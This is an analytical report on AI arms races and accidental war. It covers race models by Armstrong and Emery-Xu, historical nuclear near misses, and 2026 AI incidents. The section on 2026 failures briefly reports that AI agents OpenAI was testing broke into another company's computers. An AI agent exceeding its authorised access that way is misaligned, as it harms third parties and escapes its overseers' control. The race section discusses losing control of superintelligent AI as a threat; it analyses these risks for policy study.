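| Rival catches up | 2% falls to 1%, then returns to 2% | 1% rises to 2.5% | 3% rises to 3.5%, then to 4.5% |

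(Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because both events could happen in the same year. The difference is at most 0.05 percentage points.)

The choice also depends on how much harm an attack or an accident would do. If an attack would do twice as much harm as an accident, superiority is the better choice in the starting example, because it lowers the expected harm from 5 units to 4.5. In general, superiority is worth having when the reduction in attack risk times the harm from an attack exceeds the increase in accident risk times the harm from an accident.

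The last row of the table is the most worrying for a planner. If technology spreads as quickly as Danzig expects, the benefit of superiority is temporary, but the more dangerous systems remain in service on both sides. A country might still have to develop them, because falling behind could raise the attack risk well above 2 per cent. A fair assessment compares the risks of developing them with the risks if the rival got the technology first, not with a world in which nobody has it.

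Danzig wants the Pentagon to move some of its effort from planning for enemies to planning for accidents, and to design systems that can fail without disaster. He also wants the Pentagon to help opponents control their own technology through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. He doesn't recommend giving up the pursuit of better technology.

### Whether engineers can prevent the accidents

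The accident risk that comes with superiority depends partly on whether engineers can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power instead of trying to perfect them.

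Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the idea that such accidents are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that designers should identify the dangerous states a system could enter, set limits that keep the system out of those states, and make sure somebody or something enforces the limits.

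NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and turned off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Neither the legs nor the software had broken. The programmers' instructions didn't say that the software had to ignore that jolt, and a backup copy would have had the same flaw. Perrow sees such an accident as an example of how complex systems surprise people, while Leveson attributes it to engineers failing to specify a limit that they could have specified.

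US Navy submarine losses fell after the Navy began certifying hulls, which supports Leveson, while Sagan's history of near-catastrophes in American nuclear forces supports Perrow. The cases differ because the Navy owns the whole submarine and can refuse to let it dive, whereas nobody has that authority over two rival militaries whose sensors and weapons react to each other. Even if both sides designed their own systems well, neither could set limits for the combined system.

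In terms of the illustrative calculation, Leveson's methods might hold the rise in accident risk to 1.75 per cent inside one country's forces. They can't do the same for accidents caused by interaction between rivals unless the rivals share enough information to design against such accidents.

### A model of a race to build AI

Governments in a race may not use the safety methods they have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

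The model has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster.

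Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is the extra chance of a disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The gain equals this loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

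With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1 and no risk of disaster. With five teams it gives *s* = 0.4, so the risk is 60 per cent. More competitors make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerns information. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

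| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is uncommon. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often. Knowing everyone's capability therefore tends to raise the risk, but not always. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know everyone's.

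The model shows which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for the United States and China. It also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that the team with the best score always wins, and that the loser's work does no harm. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model, which gives rivals a reason to build trust even if they keep competing.

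### When it helps to know about a rival

Luck affects real research, so the team with the best score may not win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added a variable for how decisive a lead is. If state *i* is ahead of state *j* in performance by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

where *m* measures decisiveness and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, the chance of winning is 62 per cent when *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 10. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains from cutting corners, so higher decisiveness usually means more danger.

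This changes the result on information. When both states' capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until the decisiveness parameter *m* reaches about 6.

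Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile gap. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the United States responded by building its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by revealing its true numbers. The case fits their model imperfectly, because the model is about who first masters a dangerous technology and the missile race was largely about quantity.

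In later models, developers can change speed as they go. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), delays in observing a rival can keep two firms racing forever. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms to hold back together. These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams choose only once and so can't reward a rival for slowing down. Rivals with an agreement need to know whether the other side is keeping it, but rivals without one may become reckless if they know the other is close behind.

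Safety research could also change how fast developers move. If it persuades governments that AI is safe enough to use, they might deploy it earlier and lose some of the safety benefit, as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu can't test this, because in both of them more safety always means slower development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer, with a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research gradually raises the level of capability they can reach without danger. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back, but even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can, both firms still race under some conditions.

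Two developers who would both prefer safety can still race because each expects the other to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two developers are each either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development has a 60 per cent chance of ending in disaster, a developer facing a safe rival expects 59 points from being safe and about 49 from being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it expects about 5 points from being safe and 27 from being unsafe. Each therefore does best by copying the other. This holds for disaster risks between about 52 and 92 per cent. Below that range both are unsafe, and above it both are safe.

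### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Some people who worry about AI disasters still want the United States to race China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could get well ahead of China, then use part of its lead to slow down and make its AI safe. It could also negotiate international safety rules from that position.

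Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first part of this. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.8 ahead has a 20 per cent risk. A larger lead reduces the risk because the leader can slow down and still win.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing is nevertheless a bad bet, for three reasons. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And the winner might lose control of AI far more intelligent than people, which could end in human extinction. Racing makes losing control more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages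 secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the United States got ahead. China would have to accept American dominance without attacking first, and the US government would have to want to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether very advanced AI would do what people intend. Leaders in the model slow down because they know exactly how far ahead they are and gain nothing from a larger lead. Real governments don't know their own lead or their rival's progress precisely, and the Pentagon has already chosen to put speed first.

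A country may also lose its lead before it can use it to make AI safe. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These 2025 figures come from tests, which may miss differences in computing power or in unreleased models. But they show that a country can lose most of a measured lead in about a year, and making very advanced AI safe might take longer.

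The effect of a lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state that is moderately hostile or not very capable will hold off using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford's group found in a 2021 model that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If so, a large American lead would be safest with a rival that doesn't much mind losing. Aschenbrenner wants the lead because he thinks losing to China would be terrible, and China may feel the same about losing to the United States.

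The case against racing has weaknesses too. If China were going to race whatever the United States did, an American slowdown would give up the lead without removing the danger. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but they rely largely on its public words and behaviour, and a government could race in secret. Their warnings about extinction also depend on how capable AI becomes and whether people can control it, which they accept is uncertain. Some of their proposals make sense whether or not the United States races. No government wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI, so the United States could share methods for preventing this while still competing.

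In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued that "arms race" was the wrong term because military spending on AI was too small and AI was too general a technology. He still thought that believing in a race could lead militaries to shorten testing and field unsafe systems. His judgement about spending may be out of date, but his warning still holds because, as the game with safe and unsafe developers shows, both sides may race if each thinks the other is racing.

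One country's lead can also cause accidents on the other side. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that how countries use AI in their nuclear forces will depend mainly on how confident they are that they could retaliate after a first strike. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to let machines speed up its decisions, even if the machines are unreliable, while a confident government has little reason to do so. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to test this yet, because countries have only begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

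His argument suggests that the kind of lead matters as much as its size. American AI that could track Chinese submarines and mobile missiles would threaten China's ability to retaliate, while AI that writes better software or finds faults in American submarines would not. Experts disagree about whether AI will ever track these weapons well enough to disarm a nuclear power, and the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat it. But China's decisions would depend on what its leaders feared, and they might respond by giving an early-warning algorithm more authority and its operators less time to check it.

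## What the history of wars and near misses shows

Almost every war has started with a decision to fight, but governments have often based that decision on a false belief. Several times since 1945, a false alarm or a misunderstood signal has reached people who controlled nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how close those events came to causing a war, which is one reason estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

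### Whether wars begin by accident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. In *The Causes of War* he concluded that governments intend to fight, though they may not intend a long war or a defeat. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) applies this to Taiwan, arguing that a military mishap can serve as a pretext for war but cannot cause one. In 1999 an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died both times, but there was no serious possibility of war.

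These cases show that two rivals can have a fatal accident in peacetime without going to war. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, because in 1999 and 2001 neither government expected the other to attack within days.

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted pre-emptive wars, the kind that a false alarm could most easily start. He defined a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. This excludes attacks motivated by greed, or by fear of how strong a rival will be in ten years. Among all the wars between states since 1816, Reiter found only three pre-emptive ones: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) lists 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, so three would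 be about 4 per cent.

*Striking First* (Betts, 2003) explains that pre-emption is rare because a government can seldom tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or as a precaution. Striking first is also politically damaging. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, expected an attack within hours but refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support.

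Even so, the three cases are not all reassuring. Betts thinks that Israel had good evidence in 1967 that it would be attacked, but that American forces would almost certainly not have gone on to attack China in 1950. If he is right, China entered a major war partly to forestall an attack that was very unlikely to happen.

Lindley's own count is much higher. He estimates that 29 per cent of the 79 wars were either pre-emptive or preventive (a preventive attacker wants to fight before its rival grows stronger), with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. He counts a war if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so they can't separate the two types and don't contradict Reiter. Together, the two counts suggest that fear starts a fair number of wars, but that the feared threat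 is usually years away rather than imminent.

However, *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* examines three nineteenth-century wars between the United States and Native nations and concludes that war can occur by accident. One is the Black Hawk War of 1832. The Sauk leader Black Hawk had crossed the Mississippi into Illinois with about a thousand people, including many women and children. When he found little support there, he sent men with a white flag to a militia camp. The militiamen seized them and fired on others who were watching from a distance. Black Hawk's warriors fought back, and the war that followed killed most of his people.

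Blainey could still call the war intentional because the militiamen chose to shoot, but neither Black Hawk nor the US government chose to start fighting that day. The usual statistics also miss cases like this, because lists of wars between states leave out wars against peoples whom other governments did not recognise as states.

The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) is sceptical of accidental war, but accepts that it becomes more likely when rivals communicate badly or leaders lack full control of their forces, as with a rogue artillery commander, fighter pilot or submarine captain. Pottinger and Turpin argue that rogue commanders have rarely started wars since the telegraph let governments reach them. They accept Blainey's exception of 1931, when Japanese army officers seized the Manchurian city of Mukden without permission from Tokyo, but doubt that a Chinese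 general could do the same today.

### Wars that the attacker got wrong

Blainey's claim is consistent with frequent miscalculation. He thought over-optimism regularly preceded war, and a leader who starts a war because he wrongly expects a quick victory has miscalculated. Pottinger and Turpin give the example of Russian battalions that entered Ukraine in February 2022 with only a few days' rations.

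In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut tried to measure how often states miscalculate when they start wars. They assumed that states start wars intending to win, and counted any war the initiator failed to win as a miscalculation. Initiators won 73 per cent of their wars in the nineteenth century, 43 per cent of the 47 wars since 1900 and 33 per cent of the 23 since 1945.

Judging decisions for war by their outcomes has problems. A state that correctly puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent will still lose or draw four times in ten. A government may also accept poor odds because it finds the existing situation intolerable. President Sadat of Egypt probably didn't expect to defeat Israel in 1973, but he hoped that a war would bring enough outside pressure to recover lost territory. Lindley and Schildkraut acknowledge this example but reply that even Sadat would have preferred to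 win, which is true but doesn't make his decision a miscalculation. Kapitonenko's *Mistaken and Accidental Wars* also objects to judging decisions this way.

The post-1945 figure is also imprecise, because it covers only 23 wars and each one changes the rate by more than 4 percentage points. Still, the rate has fallen a lot since the nineteenth century, and Lindley and Schildkraut point out that bad luck should not affect attackers more than defenders. Miscalculation is probably common, even if their figures overstate it.

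Win rates also don't show what the attacker was wrong about. A leader who overrates his army may still be open to deterrence, while one who wrongly expects to be attacked fits Jervis's spiral model. A ministry therefore can't use win rates to decide how to divide its effort between deterrence and communication.

### July 1914

The First World War is the most disputed case. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised in early July to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops invaded Belgium.

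Historians agree on these dates but not on what the leaders wanted or expected:

| Reading | What it depends on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| German leaders wanted a major war, or at least readily accepted one | They encouraged Austria-Hungary knowing that Russia would probably fight | The German chancellor urged some restraint on Vienna at the end of July |
| Mobilisation plans forced each power to follow the others | Leaders thought that a delay of days could be disastrous, and had not grasped where mobilising would lead | Leaders hesitated over mobilisation because they knew it could mean war |
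| Several governments wanted a smaller war than they got | They expected other powers to stay out, or a quick victory | Some leaders had warned of a long and destructive war |

The German historian Fritz Fischer made the best-known case for the first reading, and Lieber's more recent work supports it. Betts favours the second, and Reiter relies partly on it when he counts the war as pre-emptive. Lindley and Schildkraut attribute the third to the political scientist Jack Levy.

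The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the idea that leaders lost control. On 29 July the tsar approved general mobilisation, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and approved it again the next day. The tsar was under great pressure, but he was still making a choice, because he changed the order twice out of fear of its consequences. Trachtenberg doesn't put all the blame on Germany. According to a summary on H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, he thinks Fischer overstated his case and finds that Russian and French leaders were also thinking about fighting before the balance turned against them.

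Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, writes that modern researchers see the First World War as the result of deliberate choices, yet deterrence and spiral theories still assume that war can begin by accident. That research is a good reason to stop using 1914 as the standard example of an accidental war. It remains a strong example of miscalculation, since German planners expected to defeat France within weeks. An earlier and clearer British promise to fight might have helped prevent the war if German leaders were gambling on British neutrality, but it would have helped less if they wanted war whatever Britain did, as they may have.

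### Four near misses

Nuclear weapons make the record of earlier wars less useful, because a government that fears a missile attack has minutes to decide instead of days. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, distinguishes two ways such a government could use nuclear weapons by mistake. It could act on false information, or its command system could break down.

The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to a breakdown of command on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had found it in the Atlantic and were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew apparently never received the message. The submarine was dangerously hot, its batteries were nearly flat and it had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

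Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard B-59 and helped calm him. The submarine surfaced and later left the area. Other officers from the same mission have disputed Orlov's account, so how close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain. It is better established that he had a nuclear weapon, was under what felt like an attack, and could not be told otherwise by anyone in Moscow.

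Before dawn on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. The warning was false because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. It also appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

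The safeguard worked because the sensors were separate from the faulty display. NORAD then built a separate testing facility, which dealt with that cause, but in June 1980 a failed computer chip produced more false warnings. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. He reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm that nothing was coming. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from high clouds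 had triggered the warning.

By not reporting an attack, Petrov removed one source of pressure at a bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Popular accounts often describe him as the man who prevented a nuclear war, but he could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. They later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. In Sagan's account, this sort of treatment leads organisations to hide their failures.

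Both superpowers had some weapons that could survive a first strike, as Schelling recommended, so officers in 1979 and 1983 had at least some reason to hesitate.

In the most recent of the four cases, on 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

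No safeguard stopped the missile after launch. There was no crisis because the missile carried no warhead, hit nothing important and came during a fairly calm period, and because Pakistan waited for an explanation instead of retaliating. Pakistan did complain that India had not warned it immediately. If the missile had hit a crowded building during a border clash, waiting two days for an explanation would have been much harder.

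Weapons accidents, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, can also happen without any part breaking. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a US Navy pilot who was told to aim at the aircraft ahead of him and fire a dummy missile. When he did, an antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile that was in a better position. The pilot did not know that the software could switch missiles.

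### The argument over Able Archer 83

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which staffs practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war in Europe. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert in response.

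Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe there was a real danger of war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was much more worried, and thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles later argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet commanders understood the exercise well enough and took only limited precautions.

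The aircraft alert is good evidence that some Soviet officers took the exercise seriously. It is weaker evidence about the Politburo, because a cautious commander might put aircraft on alert even if he thought an attack very unlikely. Sceptics find no sign in the available records that the leadership discussed an imminent attack that month. But many Soviet military files remain closed, so the lack of evidence doesn't settle the question.

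Perroots's decision seems sensible whether or not the Soviet Union was frightened. If it was, a higher American alert could have made things worse, and if it was not, he gave up little by waiting. The Americans did not understand until afterwards how the exercise might have looked from Moscow, which is worrying even if the Politburo was calm.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Misidentification can kill many people without starting a larger war. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The crew radioed warnings, but the airliner's pilots may not have realised that these were meant for them.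 The captain fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Iran rejected the American explanation and called the attack deliberate, but it didn't widen the war with the United States. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and it accepted a ceasefire later that month. Some Iranian leaders seem to have taken the attack as a sign that the United States would do whatever it took to stop Iran from winning.

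Iran did not go to war after the United States shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. This supports Pottinger and Turpin's view that leaders don't go to war over a mishap unless they expect to gain from the war. But Iran held back because it was weak, and it would be risky to expect the same restraint from a strong state that believed a rival had shot down its airliner on purpose. The United States expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. An apology may affect the immediate outcome less than whether the victim is strong enough to fight.

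### How researchers estimate the risk

The simplest estimate uses only the fact that no nuclear war has happened in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance of one is the same each year, *p*, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make the observed outcome less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they would not reject is roughly 3 divided by the number of years, known as the rule of three. Here it is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

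That is an upper limit and not a best guess, as the table shows:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

The 81 years without a large nuclear war are only weak evidence about the annual risk. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent were equally likely should now consider the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher one. This calculation assumes that the risk was the same in 1962 as in 1995. The record may also make the risk look lower than it was, because a large nuclear war might have left no survivors to study it.

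In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles. They used a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works backwards through the steps needed to produce it. Something harmless has to trigger a warning. Officers then have to miss the mistake, so that the warning moves up through a series of emergency conferences. Finally, leaders have to believe it and order a launch before anyone discovers the truth. The model treats alarms and crises as random events with average yearly rates, and allows for leaders being more likely to believe a warning during a crisis.

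In the eighteen months to June 1980, according to a Senate report, American officers held 147 conferences to assess possible missile threats and four at the next, more serious level, or about 2.7 serious alarms a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of these serious alarms occur during a crisis, that officers fail to resolve 10 per cent of those in time, and that leaders launch in 10 per cent of the unresolved cases. The yearly risk of a launch is then 2.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.13 per cent. If the last two figures are each 30 per cent instead, the risk is about 1.2 per cent.

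Nobody has good data on those last two steps, since no leader has ever received a false warning in a crisis and decided whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues therefore used ranges, and their results ran from a few hundredths of a per cent to several per cent a year, which is too wide to show whether false alarms are a bigger danger than deliberate attack. The tree is more useful for comparing safeguards. For example, planners can estimate how much the risk would fall if leaders had ten more minutes to decide.

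Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) gave an older, more alarming estimate in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They used NORAD's figures to examine a policy of launching as soon as sensors reported an attack, and concluded that in a lengthy crisis there would be about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger a launch. Because the result depends heavily on that policy, it is a strong argument against launching on warning alone, but it doesn't mean that every long crisis has had an even chance of ending in nuclear war.

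### Fragile safeguards or good ones

Planners can draw opposite conclusions from the same four near misses. One might expect luck to run out, while another might note that a person, a second sensor or a missing warhead prevented disaster each time. Leveson's view of the past is closer to the second. She writes that false alarms in nuclear command systems never led to a loss, mostly because engineers designed the systems very conservatively. But she doesn't expect that record to last if the Pentagon adds complicated software, and she wants to keep AI out of these systems because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough.

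Counting more near misses doesn't settle how large the yearly risk of war is. If historians found twice as many serious alarms as anyone had thought, alarms would turn out to be more common, but since none led to war, each one would also look less likely to do so. Under the rule of three, these effects cancel. The upper limit on the chance of war per alarm is 3 per cent if there were 100 alarms in 81 years and 1.5 per cent if there were 200, but the upper limit on the yearly risk is 3.7 per cent in both cases.

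The details of each case are more informative than the number of cases. In 1979 officers checked the warning against independent sensors, as the system's designers had intended. Another crew would probably have done the same, which gives some reason to trust that procedure. B-59 had a senior officer on board who might easily have been on another submarine, and this suggests that a safeguard was missing.

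Secrecy makes the record harder to use. The story of B-59's nuclear torpedo became widely known only in 2002, forty years after the crisis, and Petrov's alarm was secret until the 1990s. The American government did not release the 1990 report on Able Archer until 2015. China, Pakistan or North Korea may have had similar cases that outsiders know nothing about. But the cases that do become public may be the most dramatic ones, told decades later by people who remember their own part as decisive.

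Successful deterrence is just as hard to observe. Betts argues that North Korea and Iraq attacked their neighbours in 1950, 1980 and 1990 only when the United States had failed to deter them. He adds that North Korea has not invaded the South again while American troops have stayed to defend it. This is a reasonable case for deterrence, and a better one than pointing to years of peace. But North Korea also suffered enormous destruction as a result of the first invasion, and its allies may not have wanted to support another.

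## AI failures of 2026 and how governments classified them

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. No adversary planned either event, though the second looked like an attack to its victim. How officials classified each event affected who dealt with it.

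### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN first reported that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Israeli news site Ynetnews gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces, was working with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence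 report, and circulated it.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials re-examined the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

All four of CNN's sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the boarding preparations to only two of the sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the destination, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify one.

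The most alarming quotation, that the report "almost started a war", is the least certain part of the story. Some outlets attribute it to the person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people. The quotation is also a judgement about something that did not happen. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* more cautiously notes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether boarding would have led to a clash.

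The embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001 did not lead to war, but American forces would have boarded this ship on purpose. If the cargo was innocent, Chinese officials would have known that and might have seen the nuclear claim as a pretext.

Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. The dispute moved slowly enough for the two governments to agree on an inspection, which took place in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals.

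### Which safeguards failed

The ship case had several points at which someone could have caught the error:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The analyst checks the chatbot's answer against the original intelligence | The check failed, or the analyst skipped it |
| Someone else reviews the report before it circulates | The review failed, or nobody did one |
| The format tells readers that the work meets professional standards | It misled them, because AI had copied the format |
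| One set of rules covers how to verify AI output | No such rules existed, according to officials who spoke to CNN |
| Officials look at the evidence again before using force | This worked, but only shortly before the boarding |

The first two rows are uncertain. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the military applied or whether the analyst knew about the error.

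The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. A commander cannot repeat every analyst's work, so she relies partly on a report's format as a sign that trained people have weighed the sources. If the analyst had presented the answer as a chatbot's, the commander would have had more reason to question it.

The military was lucky if the ship intelligence was re-examined only because one official had doubts, but if a rule required that check before a boarding, as NORAD's procedures did for missile warnings in 1979, it will probably work again.

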